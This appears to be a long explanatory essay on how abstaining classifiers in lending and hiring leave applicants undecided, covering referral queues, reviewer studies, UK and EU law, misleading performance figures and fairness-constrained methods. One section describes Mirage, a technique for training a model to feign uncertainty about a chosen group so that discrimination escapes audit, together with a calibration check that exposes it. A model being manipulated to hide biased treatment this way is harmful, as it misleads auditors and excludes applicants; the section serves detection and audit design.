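Suppose the imaginary lender gets 1,000 applications a week and refers the 350 with confidence below 0.8 to its staff. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 175 hours. If the staff have only 140 hours, they review 280 applications and the backlog grows by 70 a week. After eight weeks, 560 applications are waiting, and a new referral has to wait two weeks for review.

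The lender could cut each review to 24 minutes, which would stop the backlog growing but leave less time for the most complicated files. It could also lower the threshold to 0.7. Only the 100 weekly applicants with a 0.55 probability of repaying would then need a review, and the staff could clear the backlog in just over three weeks. But the system would automatically refuse the 100 weekly applicants with a 0.30 probability, 30 of whom would have repaid.

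Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that the best threshold does depend on the backlog. If an error costs $c_e$ and one more referral costs $M(b)$ when $b$ cases are already waiting, the system should refer cases on which the model's accuracy is below

$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}$$

$M(b)$ includes the cost of the review and the delay it adds for later cases. It also varies with the time remaining, which this formula leaves out. This is Chow's rule with a penalty that changes with the queue, and no one is referred when the queue is full. If the penalty for an error is 1 and the penalty for a referral is 0.2 in a quiet week and 0.3 in a busy one, the confidence required for an automatic decision falls from 0.8 to 0.7. An applicant with a 0.30 probability of repaying would be referred to a loan officer in the quiet week and refused automatically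 in the busy one.

The system also gets feedback on whether a prediction was right only if an expert reviews it. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore treats the model as unreliable until there is evidence otherwise, which means it refers more cases early on. The researchers assume the experts are always right, however many cases they handle. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets human performance change with accumulated workload, and sets lower and upper limits on how much work reviewers get.

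### How well people judge

The most detailed evidence on human discretion comes from American bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large city who could override an algorithm's advice to release or detain defendants before trial. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

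The researchers measured misconduct as the share of a judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They compared each judge's rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants. Because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, the researchers estimated their behavior from the nearly random assignment of judges to cases. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

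The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar amounts of experience, so seniority would be a poor way to choose reviewers.

These results give reason to doubt referral, but they don't test it directly, because the judges chose which recommendations to override, including some for defendants at clearly low or high risk. A person has more room to improve on a prediction that is close to a coin toss. Angelova and colleagues also cite a hiring study in which managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires.

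An abstention can itself change how a reviewer decides. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients in written cases, with an AI predicting whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers identified a set of predictions to withhold, about nine in ten of which were wrong, and compared three ways of working:

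| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference properly. A loan officer might likewise count an abstention against the applicant.

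Reviewers may also have reason to be cautious without a recommendation to rely on. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient algorithmic recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the decision. A loan officer who approves an applicant on whom the model abstained lacks that protection from blame.

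### Giving people a list of possible answers

A system can give the reviewer a list of possible answers instead of abstaining, like the sets in Octadion and colleagues' experiments on photographs. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 600 people on three tasks. "Coverage" again means the share of lists that contain the right answer.

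Some participants got lists made with the same threshold for every group, which contained the right answer about 90% of the time overall. Others got lists made with a separate threshold for each group, so that they contained the right answer about 90% of the time in every group. The table shows how unequally the lists helped. A value of 1 means they improved the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every group, and higher values mean larger gaps between groups.

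| Task | One threshold | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age group | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice recording, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage widened the gap in all three tasks. To reach equal coverage, a model has to give longer, less useful lists for the group it classifies worse. In the photograph task, equal coverage increased the difference in average list length between age groups from 0.75 occupations to 3.16. These lists raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for pictures of younger people and lowered them by 9% for pictures of older people, though the decrease wasn't statistically significant.

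Cresswell and colleagues instead recommend making lists equally long for each group. For a lender, a list with both "repay" and "default" amounts to an abstention. Equal list lengths would therefore mean equal abstention rates, but probably more wrong answers for the group that is harder to classify.

### Whether withholding a prediction is discrimination

Sargeant and colleagues argue that British lenders who withhold uncertain predictions from their staff risk breaking the Equality Act 2010. The Act prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, and the lender's possible defences depend on which one an applicant can prove.

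Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. A woman who waits two weeks for a loan officer while an equally creditworthy man gets an instant approval can point to the delay as less favourable treatment, but she must also show that it happened because she is a woman. Sex isn't part of the threshold, and courts have traditionally required an "exact correspondence" between a neutral criterion and the protected characteristic. Some men fall below the threshold and some women don't, so direct discrimination would usually be hard to prove. Sargeant and colleagues point to arguments for relaxing the exact-correspondence requirement for machine learning. If she did prove direct discrimination, a good reason for the threshold generally wouldn't be a defence.

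Indirect discrimination is the more promising claim, and it has three steps:

- The applicant identifies a provision, criterion or practice. The abstention threshold qualifies.
- She shows that it puts people who share her characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
- The lender can then defend the threshold as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as accurate lending. It has to show that no less discriminatory method would do the same job.

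The second step needs figures from the lender's own system. Sargeant and colleagues rely partly on *How Costly is Noise?*, which didn't measure abstention rates, and the studies that did found no consistent pattern. A group that gets more referrals may still benefit if loan officers approve good applicants whom the model would have refused. Sargeant and colleagues accept that this depends on the facts of each case, so their statement that abstention "is not a lawful solution" is too strong.

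The Act also lets people outside the protected group bring a claim if they suffer the same disadvantage. If a threshold disadvantages women because more of them have taken years off to care for relatives, a man with the same gap in his career might have a claim.

### Selective friction

Sargeant and colleagues expect abstention to fail at the third step because they think a method they call selective friction is less discriminatory. The loan officer sees every prediction, but also sees its confidence when that is below the threshold, as a prompt to think carefully.

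Friction could reduce exclusion even if the officers added no judgment of their own. If they followed the displayed predictions for the 350 uncertain applicants, they would approve 250, of whom 160 would repay, and refuse 100, of whom 30 would have repaid. If the lender refused all 350 by default, 190 people who would have repaid would be denied loans. But the lender would also avoid the 90 defaults among the 250, so one that finds defaults expensive might still prefer to refuse them all.

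Sargeant and colleagues did not test friction against abstention, and experiments by others give their proposal little support. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues found that people did significantly better when they knew the AI had deferred to them but didn't see its prediction. An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), was more favourable. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, but showing the prediction added a negligible benefit.

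Showing reviewers a model's predictions can also pass on its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They followed both equally often, in about 55% of cases according to an earlier abstract. EU Policy Lab (2025) summarised the study and concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The experiment didn't test low-confidence warnings, which might have made people more sceptical.

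Friction would need its own legal justification, since its threshold is also a provision, criterion or practice. Sargeant and colleagues warn that officers under time pressure may mistake a low-confidence warning for evidence against the applicant. Until someone compares approval rates, errors and delays under both methods, a court would have little basis for deciding that friction is the less discriminatory option.

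### The right to human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some people a right to human intervention in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if legislation authorises them, they are necessary for a contract, or the person explicitly consents. The right to human intervention applies when the organisation relies on a contract or consent.

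In December 2023 the European Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sold scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore can't avoid the rule just by having a different company make the final decision. The judgment doesn't bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

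Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit significant automated decisions but keep tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it.

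Both versions depend on there being a decision, which is a problem for someone on whom the model abstained:

| What happens after the model abstains | Does the right to human intervention apply? |
|---|---|
| Software refuses the application | Yes, if the refusal has a significant effect |
| A loan officer studies the file and refuses | No, because a person made the decision |
| A loan officer refuses every such file without reading it | Probably, because the human involvement isn't meaningful |
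| Nobody opens the file and the application lapses | Unclear |

In the last case, the applicant could argue that the abstention decided the outcome, much as the score did in SCHUFA, though the lender could reply that it never made a decision. A job applicant whose file nobody opens because software ranked her 900th has a somewhat better argument, since the ranking largely determined her result. Either applicant would first have to find out what happened. American lenders, by contrast, generally have to respond to a completed application within 30 days.

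The law may therefore protect applicants better when the model confidently rejects them than when it abstains, because a rejection gives them an automated refusal to contest, while an abstention may leave them with only an unanswered application. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that organisations log each case's confidence score, why the system did or didn't abstain, and whether the reviewer agreed with the model. They also argue that when a decision is solely automated, the applicant's right to an explanation covers the uncertainty threshold and the abstention criteria.

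## How do performance figures hide the people left undecided?

A lender can log every abstention, as Sargeant and colleagues recommend, and still overlook the applicants its model left undecided if its managers see only summary figures. Suppose it has 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B. The model makes predictions for 90% of group A and 50% of group B, and 95% of those predictions are correct in each group.

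The lender's dashboard shows 82% coverage and no accuracy gap. But group B makes up 20% of the applicants and 56% of the undecided (100 of 180). If 60% of the undecided people in each group give up before anyone decides their case, group A loses 48 people (6% of its applicants) and group B loses 60 (30%).

Now suppose that, in both groups, the lender approves 70% of the people the model decides on and 50% of those whose files reach a loan officer. An automatic decision takes a minute, and a loan officer's review takes ten days.

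| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's predictions | 95% | 95% |
| Median time to a decision | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Approval rate among completed applications | 69% | 64% |
| Approval rate among everyone who applied | 65% | 45% |
| Share of applicants who dropped out | 6% | 30% |

The first three rows leave out everyone who gave up, so the two groups look much more alike there than in the last two rows.

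### What the usual figures leave out

Selective accuracy covers only the 820 people who got a prediction. If the model had made predictions for just 20 people in group B and got 19 right, its accuracy for the group would still be 95%. Multiplying accuracy by coverage gives the share of all applicants who got a correct prediction, which is 85.5% in group A and 47.5% in group B. A lender can't raise that share by abstaining more. But an abstention lowers the share as much as an error does, so a lender that relied on this measure alone would have a reason to guess about everyone.

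Researchers comparing abstention methods often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Risk here means the error rate among decided cases, so this is the accuracy-coverage curve turned upside down:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$$

Here $r(c)$ is the error rate when the model decides only the share $c$ of cases with the most confident predictions. A small area means few of the model's confident predictions are wrong. The area is a reasonable way to compare confidence scores, but it would be the same whether the 180 people with the least confident predictions all came from group A or all from group B.

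Calculating the area separately for each group doesn't solve the problem, because the area depends only on the order of cases within the group. Suppose the model is wrong only about the least confident tenth of each group. Its confidence runs from 0.82 to 0.99 in one group and from 0.62 to 0.79 in the other. Both groups have an area of about 0.005, which is excellent. But at a threshold of 0.8, the model decides on everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

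The automation rate can rise when applicants give up. In the example, the model decides on 82% of applicants, but its share of completed applications is 92% because 108 of the people waiting for a loan officer have left. The average time to a decision would be 1.8 days if everyone stayed, but it is 0.8 days among those who finish. A lender could therefore improve both figures by making its reviews more tedious. A safer measure of speed is the share of all applicants who have a decision within a week, which is 90% in group A and 50% in group B.

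Counting only completed applications can change the result of a discrimination test. Among completed applications, group B's approval rate is 0.93 times group A's, well above the 0.8 threshold regulators use for hiring. Among everyone who applied, the ratio is 0.69, which is below the threshold. Mortgage lenders' outcome codes let researchers calculate both ratios for home loans, but most other screening systems publish neither.

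### Upstart's published figures

Upstart, an online marketplace where banks and investors fund loans that its models assess, illustrates how much a performance figure depends on its denominator. Upstart (2025) reported 428,056 loans for the third quarter of 2025 and classed 91% of them as fully automated. It also reported a conversion rate of 20.6%, which is loans divided by the loan-offer requests it considers legitimate. That implies about 2.08 million such requests.

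The 91% is a share of the loans people took out. Of every 1,000 requests, about 187 led to a fully automated loan, 19 to a loan that needed some human involvement, and 794 to no loan.

Some of those 794 were refused, some turned down an offer, and others may only have been comparing interest rates, so the figure doesn't show how many people were excluded. The company doesn't break it down or say how many applicants had their cases sent to staff. If 19 of every 1,000 applicants got loans after staff handled their cases, the automation rate would be 91% whether staff had handled 20 cases and one person left without a loan, or 300 cases and 281 people did. An employee might also be involved for a reason unrelated to an uncertain prediction, such as having to check a payslip.

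Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) lists 558,014 loans for the second quarter of 2026, again with 91% fully automated, and a conversion rate of 19.7%, down from 21.0% a year earlier. Upstart attributes the fall mainly to its expansion into broader groups of borrowers and to a more accurate underwriting model. Better predictions can lower conversion if they reveal risks that an older model missed.

Upstart (2026) also announced a new way of calculating the conversion rate and revised its earlier figures. The old figures imply a rate of about 21.6% for the first half of 2025, while the revised rate is 19.4%. The number of loans didn't change, so the revision must have added more than 300,000 requests to the denominator.

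The automation rate covers less of the process than it used to. In Upstart's *Form 10-K* for 2024, a car loan counted as fully automated only if the company needed no human involvement up to the signing of the loan agreement. The current definition covers only the steps up to approval for car loans and home-equity credit lines. Upstart says this is because some local rules and outside parties require human action before the money is paid out. The reason is sensible, but the change means that 91% in 2024 and 91% in 2026 don't measure quite the same thing.

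Upstart plans to stop reporting its conversion rate, starting in the first quarter of 2027, because it no longer considers the rate a meaningful guide to its business performance. The conversion rate is the only one of the company's key operating metrics whose denominator includes people who didn't get a loan.

### Outcomes that the lender never sees

A real lender couldn't calculate the 95% accuracy in the example, because it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. The imaginary lender from earlier sections approved 600 of its 1,000 applicants, and 550 of them repaid. If it lent nothing to the other 400, its records would fit any accuracy from 55% to 95% across all applicants, while the true figure was 82.5%.

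The lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away in the uncertain region would have repaid, so it can't easily tell whether its threshold makes sense. If 88% of the 150 applicants with a predicted repayment probability of 0.70 would actually repay, they would be good customers as a group, but the lender wouldn't find this out because it had rejected them.

Credit analysts try to fill this gap with reject inference, a family of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. One common version works like this:

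- Train a model on the borrowers whom the lender accepted.
- Use it to score the people whom the lender refused.
- Add each refused person to the data twice. Someone with a score of 0.7 goes in as a repayer with a weight of 0.7 and as a defaulter with a weight of 0.3.
- Train a new model on the enlarged dataset.

Adding one model's guesses to the training data for a second model provides no new facts about anyone's behaviour. The second model mostly learns to reproduce those guesses, and the larger dataset can make them look better supported than they are.

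Another version gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble refused applicants. If the lender accepted one in four applicants with a certain type of file, each accepted borrower with that type of file counts four times. But a strict threshold may exclude every applicant of that type, leaving no borrowers to reweight.

Both versions of reject inference assume that accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded facts would repay at the same rate. Suppose a loan officer sees 100 newly arrived professionals and approves the 20 who bring a letter from their employer. Nineteen of them repay. If nobody records the letters, reject inference will give the other 80 a repayment rate of about 95%, even if their true rate is 70%. Analysts can reduce the estimate for refused applicants, but the result then depends on the size of the reduction they choose.

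Real outcomes from other lenders are better evidence. In a letter to shareholders, Upstart says it expanded the training data for a new model to include people who had applied to it but never taken one of its loans, by matching them to similar loans they took elsewhere. Upstart says accuracy improved more than 100 times as much on loans it hadn't previously won as on those it had. It doesn't give the size of either improvement, so the ratio is hard to interpret. A gain of 0.01 percentage points on the loans it had won and just over one point on the others would fit.

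Blattner and Nelson used a similar approach, judging mortgage applicants by how they handled other debts. Neither approach helps with people who received no credit from any lender.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that moves forward and divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool scores applicants, the auditor does the same with the share of each group scoring above the median. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

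The city's rules let the auditor leave a group out of these ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must include a justification for the omission, the group's size, and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves.

A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough to measure. Among 10,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 150 because it falls below the 2% threshold. Yet if 20% of that group moved forward, compared with 40% of the most successful group, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Among 500 applicants, a group of 10 meets the threshold and must be included, although one person's result changes its selection rate by 10 percentage points.

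Applicants whose sex or ethnicity is unknown are easier to overlook. The summary must include their number, but the mandatory calculations exclude them and the rules don't require a selection rate for them. If 3,000 of 10,000 applicants didn't give their sex or ethnicity and the tool advanced only half as many of them as it should have, the published ratios wouldn't change.

The rules have no separate category for applicants on whom a tool abstains. If an employer counts them as not selected, its figures will include any gap the abstentions cause. If it leaves them out until a recruiter decides, those who never hear back are never counted, just as they were left out of the approval rate among completed applications. An audit could give a ratio of 0.93 or 0.69 for the same tool, depending on whether the denominator includes these applicants. The required ratios also don't cover age or disability,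 both of which are at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### Abstention as a pretext

The figures discussed so far mislead unintentionally, but a lender could also hide people deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that labels applicants it wants to avoid as "uncertain", because openly refusing them could attract regulators' attention.

The researchers built a training method, Mirage, to show that this is possible. The lender chooses a region of applicants, such as people in a particular occupation. Outside that region, the model trains normally. Inside it, training pushes the model towards these target probabilities:

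$$t(\ell) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } \ell \text{ is the correct answer} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$C$ is the number of possible answers, and $\varepsilon$ controls how strongly the model favours the correct one. With two answers and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4. The model still picks the right answer, but at a threshold of 0.8 it abstains on everyone in the region. An audit that checks only whether the model's predictions are correct will not detect this.

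The manipulation does leave a trace in the model's calibration. If the model is 60% confident about a set of people and right about 95% of them, it is far too cautious. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an outside auditor look for such gaps on a reference dataset. A standard measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap in each:

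$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of people in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. The measured error depends heavily on which people are included. If the lender targets 100 of 1,000 applicants and the model is perfectly calibrated for the rest, the error is 35 percentage points among those targeted but only 3.5 points overall. The auditor's dataset therefore needs enough people from the suspicious region.

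A dishonest lender could also show the auditor false confidence scores. To prevent this, the lender has to supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The proof shows that the scores came from the lender's actual model and that the calibration error is below a public limit, without revealing the model's internal settings or training data to the auditor. In the researchers' experiments, the check effectively detected the mismatches that Mirage produces.

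Failing a calibration check doesn't prove bad intent, because careless training can also make a model underconfident. A lender acting in bad faith can also pass. Suppose a lender knows that employers' letters would show which new arrivals are likely to repay, and deliberately doesn't ask for them. Its model gives every new arrival a 0.7 chance of repaying, and 70% of them would repay, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though it abstains on them all.

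Selective labels also make calibration hard to check. To measure accuracy in the suspicious region, the auditor needs to know whether people there repaid, but the lender may never have lent to any of them. The check is easiest where the auditor can see outcomes whatever the institution decides, which is rarely true of loans or jobs.

### A minimum set of figures

An organisation that abstains could make the effects visible by publishing a few figures for each group, counting everyone who started an application:

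- **Applicants and coverage:** how many people applied, and the share on whom the model gave a prediction. People whose group is unknown get their own row.
- **Outcomes of the undecided:** how many the organisation accepted, refused, lost through withdrawal or an incomplete file, or still has waiting.
- **Acceptance rate:** the share of all applicants who got the loan, job or policy, alongside the rate among completed applications.
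- **Time:** the share of all applicants who had a decision by a fixed day, so that people who gave up count as not having one.
- **Accuracy and calibration:** both figures for the cases the model decided, and calibration for the uncertain region too, with the number of known outcomes and the method used to estimate any others.

Reports should give a range as well as a single figure for small groups. In the opening example, 95 correct predictions out of 100 in group B are consistent with a true accuracy between about 89% and 98%. Very small groups may also need privacy protection. Combining several years of data helps with both problems and is usually better than leaving the group out, although it can hide recent changes.

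A breakdown by sex and ethnicity would still miss the returning carer and the accountant who used to make pastry. The organisation could also break the figures down by type of record, such as no credit file, a short history, a long gap in employment or documents its software couldn't read. It already has that information for most applicants, and it can count how many people with a six-year gap never got a decision without knowing the reason for the gap.

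## How can the objective be made to count the people left undecided?

The number of applicants left undecided depends on what the system minimises, so publishing figures about them doesn't change it. The standard objective adds a fixed penalty $d$ for each abstention, which a lender will naturally base on its own costs. The lender could raise the penalty to cover what applicants lose, or limit the share of each group that the model may leave undecided.

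### Charging for the applicant's loss

Suppose the imaginary lender's $d$ of 0.2 covers only its own costs, such as a loan officer's time. The lender then adds 0.15 for what an applicant loses on average through delay, paperwork and the chance of ending up without a loan, which raises $d$ to 0.35. The best threshold, $1-d$, falls from 0.8 to 0.65, and the undecided band narrows from 0.2–0.8 to 0.35–0.65.

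| | $d = 0.2$ | $d = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided applicants | 350 | 100 |
| Undecided applicants who would repay | 190 | 55 |
| Bad payers predicted to repay | 50 | 95 |
| Good payers predicted to default | 5 | 35 |

The model decides on 250 more people and is wrong about 75 of them. Under the new penalty, this improves the model's score, because 250 abstentions would count as much as 87.5 errors. But 30 of the 75 are good payers whom the lender now refuses automatically, and a loan officer might have approved them.

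A flat charge is crude because the loss falls mainly on people who would have repaid, and it depends on what happens after the referral. Take the earlier costs of 5 for a bad loan, 1 for a lost customer and 0.5 for a review. Add 2 for the applicant's own loss when a good payer gets no loan, which makes 3 in total. If 40% of referred applicants give up and the loan officer judges the rest correctly, the expected costs for someone with probability $p$ of repaying are

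$$\text{approve: } 5(1-p) \qquad \text{refuse: } 3p \qquad \text{refer: } 0.5 + 0.4 \times 3p$$

When the applicant's loss is counted, referral gives the lowest total loss for scores between about 0.28 and 0.73, instead of between 0.5 and 0.9. The 200 applicants at 0.85 now get their loans at once instead of being referred, and the 100 at 0.30 get a review instead of an automatic refusal. The number of undecided people falls from 450 to 350.

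The lender can measure its drop-out rate and the cost of a review, but the applicant's loss of 2 is a judgement, and there seems to be no published estimate to base it on. *Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind* (2025), a statistical paper on reporting research findings, gives a partial answer by setting the loss from abstaining equal to the loss that remains after someone collects new data and predicts from it. Abstaining then carries a smaller loss when a payslip will settle the case than when no new data will.

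*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with cars that exchange hazard warnings, in which the results depended on what the cars did after abstaining. Cars that stayed unsure and did nothing missed more hazards than cars that had to choose immediately. Cars that waited for more reports, then made their best guess if they were still unsure, missed fewer hazards and raised fewer false alarms. The paper calls abstention "a waiting state with a resolution policy", which would also describe a well-run referral.

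### Penalties and floors for groups

A higher price for everyone can still leave one group undecided far more often than another. For each group $g$, let $\pi_g$ be its share of applicants, $E_g$ the share of its members who get a wrong prediction, and $U_g$ the share left undecided. The lender could minimise

$$\sum_g \pi_g\big[E_g + (d+\lambda_g)\,U_g\big]$$

where $\lambda_g$ is an extra penalty for each undecided person in that group. Or it could drop the penalties and require a minimum coverage $\kappa$ in every group, so that $1-U_g \ge \kappa$.

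Both versions lead to the same kind of rule. For one member of group $g$, a prediction has an expected cost of $1-\text{conf}(x)$ and an abstention costs $d+\lambda_g$. The model should therefore abstain when

$$\text{conf}(x) < 1-d-\lambda_g$$

This gives each group its own threshold. The lender can either choose the added penalty $\lambda_g$ and see what coverage results, or set a coverage floor and use the smallest $\lambda_g$ that meets it. If a group is already above the floor, $\lambda_g$ is zero.

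In the previous section's example, the model decided on 90% of group A's 800 applicants and 50% of group B's 200. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the model's confidence is 0.75 for 60 of the undecided people in group B and 0.6 for the other 40. Requiring the model to decide on at least 80% of each group lowers group B's threshold to 0.75 and leaves group A's unchanged. The model is right about 45 of the 60 people it newly decides on, so its accuracy on the people it decides on in group B falls from 95% to 87.5%. The share of all group B applicants who get a correct prediction rises from 47.5% to 70%.

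The floor has the same effect as raising the penalty for leaving someone in group B undecided from 0.2 to 0.25. A floor of 95% would raise that implied penalty to 0.4 and force decisions on people at 0.6. A fixed penalty would do this only if the lender had set it that high.

### Setting abstention rates in advance

Nicolas Schreuder and Evgenii Chzhen prefer explicit limits over penalties, because nobody can tell beforehand which penalty will produce a usable abstention rate. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* describes their method, which starts from the scores of any trained model. The operator fixes the exact share of each group that gets a prediction. Among the people who get one, the method makes favourable predictions equally common in every group, and it minimises errors within those limits. The system then abstains on people whose scores fall within a band set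 for their group.

To find the bands, the method needs a fresh sample of people whose group and records are known, but it doesn't need their outcomes, which lenders lack for anyone they refused. The abstention rates come out close to their targets even if the underlying model is poor, though accuracy still depends on the model's quality. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves how far the rates can miss those targets.

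Schreuder and Chzhen tested abstention rates from 1% to 20%, with the same rate for both sexes. On census data, the system kept to its limits, and with moderate abstention it matched or exceeded the original model's accuracy for each sex. The German credit results varied more between runs because the dataset has only 1,000 people.

When a model gave many people exactly the same score, the method missed its targets until the researchers added a tiny random number to each score to break the ties. This matters for people with thin credit files. If 100 people without a credit file all score 0.7 and the target requires decisions on 60 of them, the random numbers determine which 60.

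An operator can also use these controls to make the system abstain more often on a disadvantaged group, so that more of its members get a human review. Schreuder and Chzhen suggest this, but warn that their approach assumes the reviewers are accurate and fair.

*Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) sets a maximum abstention rate for each group, which is the same as a coverage floor. It also limits the difference between groups' results to a chosen amount and requires that no group's error rate rise above its level before abstention. For each training record with a known outcome, an optimisation program selects whether to keep the prediction, reverse it or abstain. Two neural networks then learn to imitate those choices for new people.

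On census, COMPAS and law-school data, the method generally narrowed gaps more than two earlier methods did, with little or no loss of accuracy. The guarantee of no harm applies only to the training records. The networks reproduced 76% to 98% of the program's choices, depending on the data and settings, and accuracy fell slightly for some groups on new data.

Yin and colleagues calculated how often a model must be allowed to abstain to meet a fairness target. Suppose the share of qualified people differs by 30 percentage points between two groups, and the model misclassifies 10% of each group. To bring approval rates within 5 points of each other without raising either group's error rate, the model must be allowed to abstain on at least 5.6% of the better-qualified group. If a 10-point gap is acceptable, it doesn't need to abstain. The abstentions fall on the better-qualified group, and also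 requiring equal abstention rates for both groups raises the overall error rate.

"Without harm" refers to the accuracy of decided cases in each group, so individuals can still be worse off. For example, ignoring accuracy, two groups might have approval rates of 30% and 70%. Abstaining on 10% of the second group lowers its rate to 60%, and refusing another 20% who would have been approved lowers it to 40%. The gap is now acceptable, but nobody in the first group has gained a loan.

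### Making every group gain from abstention

Jones and colleagues had found that a model's accuracy for a group can fall as it abstains more. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, change the training objective to prevent this:

$$\min\ \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\, I(Y; D \mid \Phi(X))$$

Here $\Phi(X)$ is the network's internal summary of a person's record, $Y$ is the outcome and $D$ is the group. The conditional mutual information, $I$, measures how much the group would still help to predict the outcome once the summary is known. If it is zero, the summary is "sufficient", and a model can use it to produce scores that are calibrated within every group. With such scores, as explained earlier, a group's accuracy does not fall as the threshold rises, and Lee and colleagues proved that its precision, the share of favourable predictions that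 are correct, rises too.

The method estimates the penalty by training a separate predictor for each group on the shared summary. It then adjusts the summary until the predictor for a person's own group does no better than one for a randomly chosen group.

The results in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* average accuracy, and the gap in precision between two groups, over all levels of coverage:

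| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method | Precision gap, ordinary training | Precision gap, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 93.1% | 88.7% | 22.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Celebrity photographs | 85.2% | 97.5% | 9.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Online comments | 88.8% | 94.3% | 2.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Chest X-rays | 92.9% | 93.4% | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |

The census data are the closest to screening, and narrowing the gap there lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The researchers had removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex to create a bias, so the narrowing and the loss of accuracy may both be larger than a lender would see.

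*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* points out that even perfect calibration within groups doesn't make precision equal. Suppose a lender approves everyone above 0.8. Group A has 400 people at 0.95 and 200 at 0.85, so 91.7% of its approved borrowers repay. Group B has 100 at 0.95 and 300 at 0.85, so 87.5% do. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that the most accurate way to equalise precision uses a separate threshold for each group, and that the threshold can be an upper limit, in which case the lender would approve people below it and turn away those with the best scores.

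*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to models that predict a number, such as an insurance customer's medical costs. These models abstain when the expected variance is too high. Under the paper's requirement, called monotonic selective risk, no group's average squared error may rise as the model abstains more.

An artificial example shows how a model can break this rule. One input makes outcomes less predictable for 90% of people and more predictable for the other 10%. The model mostly learns the majority's pattern, so as it becomes more selective, it keeps the minority members whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

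Shah and colleagues proved that sufficiency prevents this, and that a weaker condition does too: people with the same internal summary have the same average outcome and variance whatever their group. They built a training method for each condition. On 1,000 insurance records, the method based on the weaker condition reduced average squared error by about a third for both sexes. The test set had only about 200 people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

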